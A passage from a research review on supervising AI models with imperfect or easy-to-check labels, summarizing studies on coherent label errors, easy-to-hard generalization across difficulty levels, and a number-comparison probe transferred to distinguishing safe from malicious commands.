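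Mahbub and colleagues also compared coherent labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were scattered at random. On the surveys, the coherent labels improved accuracy by about eight points. Coherence therefore affects how strongly a set of examples steers a model, which could be harmful if the errors are coherent too.

### Verifying easy claims and trusting hard ones

Another approach is to train a model on claims that people can verify and hope that it also becomes more accurate on claims that are harder to verify. This is like predicting a romance fan's ratings of horror films from the ratings of critics who have rated everything. The approach works only if the same hidden factors govern the easy and hard cases.

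In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to rank questions by difficulty. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. For these datasets, many easy anchors could not replace anchors at other levels.

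Problems that are hard for a model often aren't hard for people. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of maths problems, but −0.08 in another. Claims that people find easy to check may therefore include some that models find hard, which could make human checks more useful. However, Kordi and colleagues did not test the step from claims people can check to claims they can't, because they needed correct answers at every level to measure success.

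Results are better when easy and hard problems follow the same procedure. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that every training method it tested except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on larger problems, even when the training problems were small. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew, and these problems also had known answers.

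Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple claims that one number is larger than another, then used it to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. With 8 billion parameters, the rate fell to 67%. The number claims are trivial to verify, but the result depended on how the larger model represented both tasks, and verifying more of those claims would not reveal that.

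They also mixed maths solutions with political value judgments that have no objective answer. Ideally, a method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the politics. None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods did this well, and their scores varied about as much for the political claims as for the maths. The scores did not reliably identify the questions the methods could not settle, whereas a Sudoku solver can identify the cells the clues leave open.
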